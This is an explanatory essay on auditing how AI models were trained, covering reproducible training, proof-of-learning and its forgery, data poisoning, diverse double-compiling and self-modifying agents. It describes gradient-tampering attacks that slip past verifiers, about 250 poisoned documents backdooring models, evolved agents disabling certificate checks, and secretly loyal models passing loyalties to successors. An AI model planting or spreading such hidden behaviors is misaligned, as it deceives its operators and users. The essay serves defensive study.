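A training run is repeatable if the same machine gives the same bits every time. Most training frameworks have a setting for this. Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder, but an outside auditor needs it, because few auditors own a cluster like the developer's. Srivastava and colleagues trained a model on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, the same seed and the repeatability setting switched on, and still got three different results.

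The differences can be large enough to hide tampering. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-weight model, on AMD and NVIDIA chips with the same starting weights and data, using standard low-precision routines. From the first step, the loss differed between the chips, by a median of 0.75 percent on educational web text and 1.19 percent on source code, and by as much as 20.1 percent. An auditor who saw differences this large could not tell whether the hardware or undeclared training data had caused them.

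### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn, a company that trains models across networks of other people's computers, released a language model whose training anyone can check one step at a time. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model's 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs, which took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tool for replaying steps on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers.

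The company's RepOps library performs every sum in one fixed order on every chip. It also makes every chip round a × b + c twice, once after the multiplication and once after the addition, because some chips would otherwise round only at the end. On a chip that keeps only three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0.0001 if the chip rounds only at the end, but to 0 if it first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same.

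Random numbers must also match across machines. An ordinary generator produces each number from its current internal state, and the way a GPU divides its work determines which number goes where. RepOps computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. A laptop that needs the five-millionth number gets the same value as the cluster, without generating the ones before it. Because the starting weights come from this sequence, an auditor who reads the sampling code can rule out doctored random numbers of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide a backdoor. The seed was 42, a common default, so there is little reason to suspect that Gensyn searched for a convenient one.

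The order of the training text also depends only on the seed and the list of data files. The software joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With 48 GPUs, GPU 5 processes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on. With 24 GPUs, each step would still use the same windows, but GPU 5 would also process windows 29, 77 and so on, which GPU 29 processes in the 48-GPU cluster.

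To check a step, an auditor's computer does the whole cluster's work in sequence:

1. It loads a published checkpoint, including the optimizer's state.
2. It uses the seed to find the text that the cluster processed in that step.
3. It computes the gradients that each of the 48 GPUs contributed, one GPU at a time.
4. It adds them in the cluster's order. The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. The auditor's computer adds up each machine's gradients, then adds machine 1 to machine 2 and machine 3 to machine 4. It combines those two sums, and finally adds the sum of machines 5 and 6.
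5. It updates the weights and compares their hash with the one that Gensyn published for that step.

For most of the run, each step covered 4.7 million tokens and took the cluster 28 seconds, or about 22 minutes on a single H100. One H100 would take more than three and a half years to replay the entire run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work. The work divides naturally into stretches of 100 steps, each about 37 hours on one H100, because an auditor checking step 12,345 has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300.

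People can audit Open-1B, but there is no public evidence that anyone has audited much of it. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have replayed, and nobody appears to have published a count as of early December 2026. The paper's main evidence comes from interruptions in training. Gensyn trained the model in seven segments, restarted each from an earlier checkpoint, and compared the hashes of the steps it ran twice. This tests repeatability on the company's own cluster. Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper reports no replay on a different number of devices.

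Volunteers would also need some coordination, because covering all 810 stretches would take about 5,900 replays on average if they picked at random. A volunteer could report a match without running anything, since the expected hash is public. All the volunteers would also use RepOps, which is proprietary, so a flaw in that library would produce the same wrong answer on every machine. Software developers usually protect against this by rebuilding the program with an independent toolchain.

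Fixed-order arithmetic is slow. On the same 48 GPUs, the standard PyTorch framework processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and RepOps processed 217,500, which made PyTorch 5.2 times as fast. On a single machine with eight GPUs, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast. These figures exclude hashing the model at every step, which slowed RepOps to 169,400 tokens a second on the 48 GPUs and made PyTorch 6.7 times as fast. The comparison also favors RepOps because it did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while PyTorch used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one machine.

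Partly because of this overhead, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 percent for OLMo 2, so a buyer who chose the auditable model would currently get a somewhat less capable one.

### Exact results without a fixed order

CertiSum avoids the need for a fixed order by preventing rounding inside the sums. It uses a format called MXFP4, in which each number takes four bits and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. All the numbers in a row are then whole-number multiples of one small unit. When the chip multiplies two rows and adds up the products, it is really adding whole numbers aₖbₖ. Its 32-bit accumulator can hold whole numbers of up to 24 bits exactly, so if

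Σₖ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

no partial sum can become too large, whatever order the chip uses, and nothing needs rounding.

Computing this total for every result would take a lot of computation, so CertiSum starts with a rough upper limit. If the absolute values in row a add up to 20,000 and the largest in row b is 12, the total can't exceed 240,000. That is far below 2²⁴, which is about 16.8 million, so the chip's fast result must be exact. On educational web text, 99.2 percent of results needed no more than 24 bits. CertiSum uses slower exact methods to recompute the results it can't certify. It uses those methods from the start for attention and most of the weight gradients, where certification rarely succeeds.

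With this method, Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical weights and optimizer states. On AMD chips, changing the number of GPUs and the division of work mid-run didn't change the results either. Compared with ordinary MXFP4 training, CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer on large inputs and up to 77.3 percent longer on small ones.

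This takes much less compute than Gensyn's method, but the evidence comes from short runs. The test across manufacturers used about 820,000 tokens in total, at 4,096 per step, compared with 400 billion for Open-1B. The time needed also depends on the text, since steps on source code took 16 to 22 percent longer than steps on web pages. The developer also has to train in a 4-bit format, which many don't use.

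A developer could also train at full speed and leave the extra work to the auditor. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplication exactly on an ordinary processor. The researchers first tested how the GPU rounds, how it treats tiny numbers and in what order it adds. A simple test of this kind is to have a chip add 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. A result of 1 means that the two large numbers canceled before the chip added the 1, while 0 means that the 1 was lost to rounding. The reproduction matched the GPU's results exactly in every test, on three generations of GPU and with 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

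Hawkeye could in principle help check models whose developers made no special preparations, as long as the original run was repeatable. However, a CPU multiplies matrices far more slowly than a GPU. The auditor would also have to reproduce the rest of each training step, including the way the cluster combined its gradients.

In a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and auditor both compute with more precision than they need and then round, which removes most differences between chips. A difference survives only when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.5001 and round up to 3, while the auditor got 2.4999 and rounded down to 2. The trainer therefore logs how it rounds such values, and the auditor uses the log to round them the same way. This gave exact matches across three types of GPU for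 an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

The paper also adapts a way of settling disputes that takes little computation. Trainer and auditor each hash the weights at every checkpoint and combine the hashes into a tree, as Sigstore's public log does with its entries. If their final results differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find the interval where they first disagree. A judge can then rerun only that interval to see who was wrong. But the auditor still has to repeat the whole training run before the dispute begins.

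### Checks with a tolerance

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation, called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier reruns training for a few of these intervals and accepts the run if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The tolerance allows for differences in hardware, but a dishonest trainer can also exploit it, and several groups have since shown how to forge these proofs.

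Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much room there is. They imagined a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. At each step, the dishonest provider adds a small push toward its own goal:

G_adv = G_normal + λ G_target.

G_normal is the honest gradient, G_target is the gradient that would produce the provider's preferred answers, and λ is the largest value that still passes the check. The goal was to change the model's answer on 100 inputs where its first and second choices were nearly tied. With no check, this worked on 86 percent of the inputs for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

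When the verifier compared weights after every step, as in proof-of-learning, the attack on Qwen3-4B failed completely. But saving the weights after every step takes an enormous amount of storage. When the verifier compared them every 400 steps, the attack succeeded on 31 percent of inputs, and when it compared them every 2,000 steps, the attack succeeded on all inputs. On an image classifier, the attack worked 60 percent of the time even when the verifier compared weights after every step.

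Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies on the fact that models tend to predict text unusually well just after training on it. A verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the trainer listed. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that this can confirm that the trainer used the listed data, but not that the trainer used no other data. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, the attack succeeded 86 percent of the time with or without this check. They tested simplified versions of other people's methods, and flipping a near-tie is easier than planting a backdoor, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real attacks.

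Their own method, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights and looks at the whole spread of differences. If a provider tampered with the gradients of 2 percent of the weights, the average difference might hardly change, but the 99th percentile would jump. The limits on acceptable differences come from honest runs on ten types of GPU. No attack succeeded in their tests, even when the verifier had evidence only from every 2,000th step, and the added computation was 14.3 percent. Most of the tests on Qwen3-4B trained only about 25 million of its weights. OVIG also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state.

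To save work, OVIG replays only a random selection of intervals and relies on financial penalties to deter cheating. A committee does the replaying, and most of its members have to be honest. Let d be the chance of catching a cheat, f the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, R the payment, L the penalty, S the money that cheating saves and V the value of a successful attack to the provider. Honesty pays better if

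(d − f)(R + L) > S + (1 − d)V.

If the audit catches 10 percent of cheats and wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of honest providers, and a backdoor is worth $10 million to the attacker, the payment and penalty together have to exceed about $95 million to make cheating unprofitable. Deposits of a realistic size can discourage a provider from skipping work to save money, but they are a weak defense against someone who badly wants a backdoor in a particular model.

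### Training Witnesses

In Liu and Sharma's method, the trainer's own machine checks the training as it runs. A program called a prover records fingerprints of the weights before and after each step, along with a hash of the data. It replays randomly chosen steps to check whether they followed the declared procedure. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, this took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can also use the finished record to check whether a particular document was in the training data.

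The fingerprints link the steps together. Without them, a trainer could swap in different weights between replayed steps. To make fingerprinting fast, the prover multiplies the weights by fixed random directions and hashes the results instead of hashing every weight. For a model with two weights and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, 2) give 2.2. Changing only the first weight to 1.1 gives 2.26, which reveals the change. The weights (1.8, 1.4) also give 2.2, but only because both weights changed by amounts that cancel out. In a real model, a change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to involve many weights at once, which makes it easier for a replay to catch.

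Since the replay happens on the trainer's machine, it avoids differences between types of chip, but the trainer also controls the computer that runs the prover. Liu and Sharma scramble part of the prover so that the trainer can't easily read or alter it, and they assume that this protection holds. A trainer trying to defeat it would have unlimited access to the program and plenty of time. Their security proof instead assumes a stronger cryptographic method, which would take more computation.

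### How many steps to replay

Several of these methods replay only a sample of steps. If a run contains k false steps and the verifier replays each step with probability p, all the false steps escape with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step escapes | 50 false steps escape | 300 false steps escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 60.5% | 4.9% |
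| 5% | 95% | 7.7% | less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |

Sampling therefore usually catches a trainer who cheats throughout the run but can easily miss one who cheats briefly. Bouger and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with just 50 training steps, and a 1 percent sample would miss all 50 about 60 percent of the time. An insider who edits a few neurons directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus technique, needs to falsify only one step. To catch that step with 95 percent probability, the verifier would have to replay 95 percent of the run.

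The formula assumes that replaying a false step always detects it. Bitwise comparison comes close to meeting this assumption, but a check with a tolerance may not. If replays detected only half of the false steps, a 1 percent sample would miss all 300 of them 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The trainer must also commit to its results before it learns which steps the verifier will choose.

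When a developer publishes its checkpoints, as Gensyn did, auditors can keep adding to the sample they check. Replaying another 5 percent of the run next year will lower the chance that a false step has gone undetected, and the developer can't change the old hashes in the meantime.

### Proofs that need no rerun

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private inputs. A company could use one to prove that it fine-tuned a public model on a dataset with a particular digest, while keeping the dataset secret. The verifier doesn't need a GPU and doesn't have to trust the company's hardware. It does have to trust the cryptography, and someone has to read the rules to check that they are correct.

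Producing such proofs for training has been slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier on 16 images. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about five months.

Adapter training is easier to prove because it changes far fewer numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per step for LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16. At those rates, proving 5,000 steps would take between 23 and 43 hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 0.2 seconds. The method replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which made the models slightly worse at predicting text. The paper also contains long passages about Wi-Fi sensing unrelated to its method, so another group should confirm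 the figures before anyone relies on them.

| Method | Largest test | Extra cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion weights, complete pretraining | 5 to 7 times the training time, plus the audit | Gensyn's library, and auditors who really replay steps |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 12 to 77% more time, plus the rerun | That chips do the basic arithmetic as specified |
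| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | Matrix multiplications | A slow rerun on an ordinary processor | That the tests captured everything the GPU does |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | Higher-precision training, log storage and a full rerun | An auditor, with a judge for disputes |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion weights, few of them trained in most tests | 14.3% more computation | Most of a committee, and honestly set limits |
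| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16 | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Cryptographic assumptions and the stated rules |

None of these methods has yet worked at the scale of a leading commercial model. Hatta considers full reproducibility unrealistic for a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices and recommends starting with small, specialized models. Fine-tuning may be the most practical place to start because it usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining. A company that fine-tuned for 1,000 steps could afford to make every step reproducible and pay an outsider to replay them all.

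### What an exact match leaves unproved

A full bitwise replay would rule out some serious attacks. If the weights match, nobody trained on undeclared data or edited the weights during the run or before release. An employee who used Lazarus on a checkpoint would cause a mismatch at the next replayed step.

But a faithful rerun reproduces anything harmful in the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, citing 2025 work by Alexandra Souly and colleagues. Souly's team pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish when given a trigger phrase, a simpler behavior than running an attacker's command. Still, the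 result means an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of a huge dataset.

Gensyn's dataset contains 332 million documents, about 80 percent of it web text by token count, and the company relied mostly on the quality filters of the people who compiled the original collections. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, they would make up about one in 1.3 million, and every auditor would train on them just as Gensyn did and report a perfect match. An auditor can know exactly which documents a model trained on without knowing what it learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an audit makes it possible to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present."

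Investigators can search open training data for suspicious documents, and search it again when someone discovers a new kind of poisoning. Because the seed determines the order of the text, they can also calculate the step at which the model saw a particular document. They could then restart training from the checkpoint before that step, leave the document out, and see whether the suspicious behavior still develops. Differences in hardware would not affect the comparison.

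Most companies that fine-tune a model don't have this option, because the base model's developer hasn't published its data. Suppose a company proves that it started from a particular open-weight model and trained it for 1,000 steps on a clean dataset. The proof establishes the correspondence claim for the company's own fine-tuning, but provides no information about how the base model's weights were produced. If the base model contained a backdoor that survives clean fine-tuning, an auditor who reran the company's training with reproducible arithmetic would get the same model, bit for bit, including the backdoor.

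If zero-knowledge proofs became fast enough, the developer of a base model could in principle publish one covering its entire pretraining run without revealing its data. Buyers would then know that the weights came from one fixed dataset, but they could not search that dataset for poisoned examples.

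## Diverse double-compiling and its counterpart for model weights

An auditor who repeats a training run with the developer's own software also reproduces anything that the software secretly adds. Programmers have the same problem with compilers, and they can use diverse double-compiling to expose a compiler that hides code in the programs it builds. The method can also be applied to model weights, but only to check for tampered training software. Hidden behaviors that come from data or from other models require weaker comparisons.

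### Thompson's attack

Compilers are programs too, so turning the source code of a new one into an executable, the file that a computer runs, requires an existing compiler. In a 1984 lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to exploit this with Unix's C compiler:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that the compiler would recognize the login program and add a secret way in.
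2. He made the compiler recognize its own source as well, and add both changes to any new version of itself.
3. He compiled the altered source once, kept the executable, and deleted the changes from the source.

After that, anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, yet every compiler built with the infected one would also be infected. Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the danger ten years earlier, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. By 2009, researchers had found a virus in the wild that infected Delphi compilers and, through them, every program they built.

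### Compiling twice

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how to detect a trusting trust attack. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler published a first paper on it in 2005 and a formal proof in 2009.

Suppose a supplier offers a compiler A with its source, s_A. The supplier says that an earlier compiler, the parent, built A, and provides the parent's source, s_P. The tester also needs a separate compiler T. If c(s, X) is the executable that compiler X produces from source s, the test consists of computing

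stage 1 = c(s_P, T)

stage 2 = c(s_A, stage 1)

and checking whether stage 2 is identical to A. In practice, there are four steps:

1. The tester rebuilds A exactly as the supplier says they built it. An infected compiler can pass this check, but a failure shows that some ingredient is missing from the supplier's account.
2. The tester compiles the parent's source with T.
3. The tester uses the result to compile A's source.
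4. The tester compares the new executable with A, bit by bit.

T and the supplier's parent compiler don't have to produce identical files, and normally they don't. They may even produce code for different processors. Stage 1 and the original parent are therefore different files, but they should behave in the same way because they come from the same source. For example, if two C compilers translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, the executables will differ, but both will print 4. In Wheeler's test, the program is a compiler and its output is A.

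If A contains Thompson's changes, stage 2 doesn't match it. T isn't built to add those changes when it compiles the parent's source, so stage 1 is clean and produces a clean stage 2.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's main result is that if stage 2 is identical to A, then A behaves exactly as its source code specifies. The proof assumes that T translates the parent's source correctly, and that the parent's source defines a compiler that can translate A's source. It also assumes that the tester carried out both compilations and the comparison on machines that did not interfere.

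A companion proof shows that an honest supplier will pass if A came from the stated source and parent compiler, and if the parent compiler is deterministic and portable, so that it gives the same output for the same input on every machine involved. If the files differ, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the test doesn't show which, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack.

T only has to compile one program correctly, the parent's source. It can be slow and full of bugs. As Wheeler points out, it can even be malicious, as long as nothing malicious in it affects this compilation. To fool the tester, an attacker would have to subvert both T and A so that they produce the same altered bits. The tester can make this very hard by choosing T after the attacker has finished, or by writing a new compiler and keeping it secret. An old compiler is also a good choice, because it is unlikely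 to contain a trigger for a program written later.

In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, however, programs that different people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler argues that this matters little for double-compiling, because the test uses one fixed input and two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying code by accident. His argument is much weaker for language models, which receive widely varying inputs and learn from overlapping collections of text.

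### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The Tiny C Compiler failed at first because of two unintentional defects. It handled some numbers incorrectly, and it left two bytes of a stored constant unset, so their values depended on the machine. The files matched once Wheeler worked around both.

A researcher had deliberately infected one of two small Lisp compilers, so the correct test result was known in advance. Stage 2 matched the uninfected compiler and not the infected one. The extra code in the infected version referred to a login program, and there is no good reason for a compiler to look for one.

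The largest test used the widely used compiler GCC, with Intel's compiler as T. The files again differed at first, because GCC stored the name of a working folder in its output and its build process reused an old library that it was supposed to recompile. After Wheeler corrected for both, every file matched bit for bit. The method works on large programs, but a tester has to reproduce details that suppliers often don't record.

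A match doesn't show that a compiler is harmless, because its source could contain something harmful. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to be quietly inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not typically detect this. Its benefit is that people who review the source know they are reviewing what runs. Training data, the nearest thing a language model has to source code, doesn't allow the same kind of review.

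### An independent training stack

No published method seems to apply Wheeler's whole procedure to model weights. The procedure could be adapted in three ways, with the training software, a helper model or the base model taking the place of the compiler. All three are untested proposals, although some related work has been published on each.

If the training software is the compiler, the training data corresponds to A's source. An auditor builds the training software from its source code with a different compiler and different math libraries, preferably for another manufacturer's chips. The auditor then runs it with the developer's data, random seed and starting weights, and compares the resulting weights with the released ones.

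The proof for diverse double-compiling applies to model weights almost unchanged. The auditor's tools must translate the training program correctly, and the program must be deterministic and portable. Ordinary training fails the second condition, but the reproducible arithmetic of Open-1B and CertiSum is designed to meet it. CertiSum produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips, which may come closest to demonstrating the method, though both runs depended on the same researchers' code.

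*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a related safeguard for checking what AI data centers are used for. Inspectors would repeat randomly sampled computations on several different trusted computing bases (the hardware and software that a check relies on). An attacker would then have to subvert all of them in the same way.

If the weights matched, the auditor could rule out a backdoor that only one toolchain adds. As with any exact rerun, a match would not rule out poisoned data or a backdoor in the base model. The base model's weights are like a large block of unreadable machine code in a compiler's source, which both compilers copy into their output.

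Speed is a bigger problem for training than for compiling. A compiler that is 100 times slower than usual might take a weekend, but Open-1B's training took about a month and would take about eight years at a hundredth of the speed. Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps would be far more manageable. Truly diverse training frameworks are also hard to find, because frameworks from different companies often call the same chip maker's math libraries.

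Wheeler's original method applies directly to the deep-learning compilers that prepare a finished model for use, since these are ordinary programs. *ImpNet* (2022) argues that preventing backdoors at this stage requires a trustworthy compiler. Double-compiling could show that the compiler matches its source, but someone would still have to read the source to check it for backdoors.

### An unrelated helper model

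Developers also use existing models to train new ones. A teacher writes example answers, a filter selects documents, and a grader scores the new model's attempts. A hidden behavior in any of these helpers could affect the new model, as subliminal learning shows for teachers. A developer could run the same pipeline twice, once with the usual helper and once with a model from an unrelated developer.

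Bitwise comparison can't reveal tampering here, because the students' weights will differ even if neither teacher model has been tampered with. The teachers will word their answers differently, and the students are trained on those answers. Wheeler's proof relies on a programming language that gives the parent compiler's source code one correct meaning, which any correct compiler preserves. No such standard determines how a teacher should answer a question, so the developer has to compare the students' behavior instead.

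This can work for a hidden tendency that needs no trigger. Suppose one student recommends a certain company in 30 percent of 1,000 shopping questions and the other does so in 20 percent. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But the gap could still come from a harmless difference between the teachers, so the developer would need several unrelated teachers to learn how much teachers without hidden behaviors vary.

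Backdoors are much harder to find this way, because the test prompts have to include the trigger by chance. If one ordinary prompt in 10 million contains it, a developer who compares the students on 100,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it. A 95 percent chance would require about 30 million prompts. The students will also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If they give noticeably different answers to 20 percent of prompts, the developer has 20,000 disagreements to examine from the 100,000-prompt test, and probably none of them involves the backdoor.

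Comparing the helpers' work before training looks more promising. If two filters read the same documents, people can inspect their disagreements, and the developer can train only on documents that both accept. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 poisoned documents and each filter misses 5 percent of them. One filter would let 500 through. Two filters with independent errors would let through only 25, but if the second filter missed half of what the first one missed, 250 would remain. That is about the number that Souly's team needed to plant a simple backdoor, so correlated errors could let the attack succeed.

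Teachers' answers are harder to compare, because a reader may see no sign of a preference that passes through subliminal learning.

### An unrelated base model

A company worried about its base model could fine-tune two base models from different developers on the same data and compare the results. The base model here corresponds to the compiler, and the fine-tuning data to the source code.

The analogy is weak because fine-tuning data specifies so little. A compiler's source code fully determines what the compiled program should do, whereas a few thousand customer service examples leave most of the base model's behavior unchanged. The two fine-tuned models can therefore differ in many legitimate ways. They may not even have the same number of weights, so the company again has to compare outputs, which reveals a hidden behavior only if the test inputs happen to include its trigger.

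An unrelated base is more useful once someone has found a suspicious input. If only one descendant misbehaves on that input, its base is the likely cause. If both do, the company should examine its own data. Each column of the table shows what the company would see if it changed only the component named in the heading.

| Origin of the hidden behavior | Independent training stack | Unrelated helper | Unrelated base |
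|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Weights differ | Both models may have it | Both models may have it |
| Helper model | Weights match | Behavior may differ | Both models may have it |
| Base model | Weights match | Both models may have it | Behavior differs if a test includes the trigger |
| Fine-tuning data | Weights match | Both models may have it | Both models may have it |

None of the comparisons reliably exposes poisoned fine-tuning data, because each keeps the data the same. A company could also vary the data, for example by training on each half separately, but it would again have to compare behavior without knowing the trigger.

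### How unrelated two models really are

Developers who have never worked together may still train on the same web pages. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. This is an unusual report of planted behavior in a widely used model, although the behavior helped users instead of turning the model against them. Other developers' models could have picked up the same behavior if they were trained on the same repositories.

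Suppose that 1 base model in 100 has a certain planted behavior. If developers acquired it independently, two bases would both have it 1 time in 10,000. If, whenever one base had the behavior, half of the other developers had also learned it from the same poisoned pages, two bases would both have it 1 time in 200, or 50 times as often.

One company may also have distilled its model from the other's, and lineage tests on the weights would miss this. So a base model from a different company is a poor guarantee of independence, especially if that company doesn't publish its training data.

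Wheeler's advice to use an old compiler suggests a partial solution. A base model finished in 2023 can't have learned from pages an attacker posted in 2025. However, it would be much less capable than a current model, so the two descendants would disagree more often for reasons unrelated to an attack. The company would also need good evidence that the old file had not changed since 2023, which a dated signature could provide.

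### Checking code as models write it

Comparing models during use avoids the search for a trigger, because the attacker has to supply the trigger for the backdoor to do any harm. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes this for generated code. Several independent models each write a solution to the same request. Every model then rates the others' solutions by how likely it would have been to write them itself. For a solution c with N tokens, the score is

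score(c) = − average over the other models of [ (1/N) Σ log P(token) ],

where P is the probability that a model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A low score means that the other models find the code unsurprising, and the system chooses the solution with the lowest score. If one model inserts malicious code that the others would hardly ever write, its solution should lose.

McDanel assumes that the models have different origins and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole solution. The second assumption is a serious limitation. Suppose the score is an average over tokens, where normal tokens score 0.5 each and five malicious ones score 8 each. In a 20-token solution, the malicious code raises the average from 0.5 to about 2.4. In a 500-token solution, it raises the average only to 0.575, which could easily be lost in the ordinary variation between programs.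 Scoring only the most surprising short passage would reduce this dilution, but it would also flag good code that is unusual.

The paper is a short proposal without experiments. Its scoring method would have trouble detecting insecure code that programmers often write, because other models wouldn't rate it as unlikely. An independent model that reviewed the code for security, instead of estimating its likelihood, might catch such a flaw. But reviewers can be wrong too, as experiments on self-modifying agents have shown.

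### Agents that rewrite themselves

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested an attack similar to Thompson's on three self-improving coding agents. Each agent attempts a set of programming tests, edits its own instructions or tools to do better, and repeats this for several generations, while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. The attacker controlled only the tests.

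The poisoned tests required the agents to fetch data from servers whose security certificates would fail a normal check. Programs check these certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, and an agent could pass the tests only by turning the check off. Roesner and Kohno then ran the evolved agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks involving websites with valid certificates.

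Two of the systems, SICA and Hyperagents, wrote insecure code on all 30 attempts in every poisoned run, but never did so after evolving on a clean version of the tests. The third, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), was harder to attack because its instructions discouraged changes that would help with only one kind of task. Roesner and Kohno had to alter those instructions, which their imagined attacker couldn't do. The altered system always wrote insecure code when it ran on Qwen3.5-397B, but never when it ran on gpt-oss-120b or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

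These results show that comparing unrelated models can expose a problem but can also miss it. In the altered DGM, comparing Qwen with Sonnet would have exposed the problem. In SICA, agents built on the same two models both wrote insecure code on all 30 attempts, so a comparison would have found no difference. The models came from different companies, but the agents had learned from the same poisoned tests. Comparing them with the original agents would have worked better, because the original agents wrote no insecure code in a separate set of tasks.

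Roesner and Kohno also tested whether further evolution would remove the problem. They continued evolving one contaminated agent from each system on different tests. The table gives the number of insecure solutions in 30 attempts.

| System | Before | After clean tests | After general security tests | After tests aimed at this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered DGM, with Qwen | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
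| SICA, with Qwen | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, with Sonnet | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Clean tests had little effect because insecure code passes them as well as secure code does. It is more surprising that the security tests failed, because the researchers had added a task about this exact flaw. But the task did not mention a secure web address, which was the wording that triggered the flaw, and the agents often handled it safely without using their contaminated instructions. The targeted tests worked better, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a conditional version, and the altered DGM still had its insecure tool.

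Automatic review was unreliable as well. In SICA, three language models review each change, and they approved the insecure instructions. In the run with Sonnet, the agent described its own behavior as a "security anti-pattern", but the reviewers only asked it to simplify the wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer instructed to veto security problems. It approved the first insecure change, partly because the agent would otherwise fail its tests, but it required a safer approach in the next generation, and all the code after that was secure.

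In Thompson's attack, the compiler put the hidden code back whenever someone rebuilt it, whereas the agents only kept an instruction that nothing had given them a reason to remove. The instruction was also in readable text, so a person or a conventional security scanner could have found it. A backdoor in the weights would be much harder to find.

### Models that help build their successors

A closer parallel to Thompson's compiler would be a model that helps train its successor and gives it the same hidden behavior. This concern comes up mostly in discussions of secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and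 that the resulting models can pass audits that rely only on their answers.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how such a loyalty could spread. The head of an AI company directs its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors, so nobody would need to repeat the original attack. The models could pass on the loyalty by writing training data, adjusting a filter, giving higher grades to loyal answers or changing the training code.

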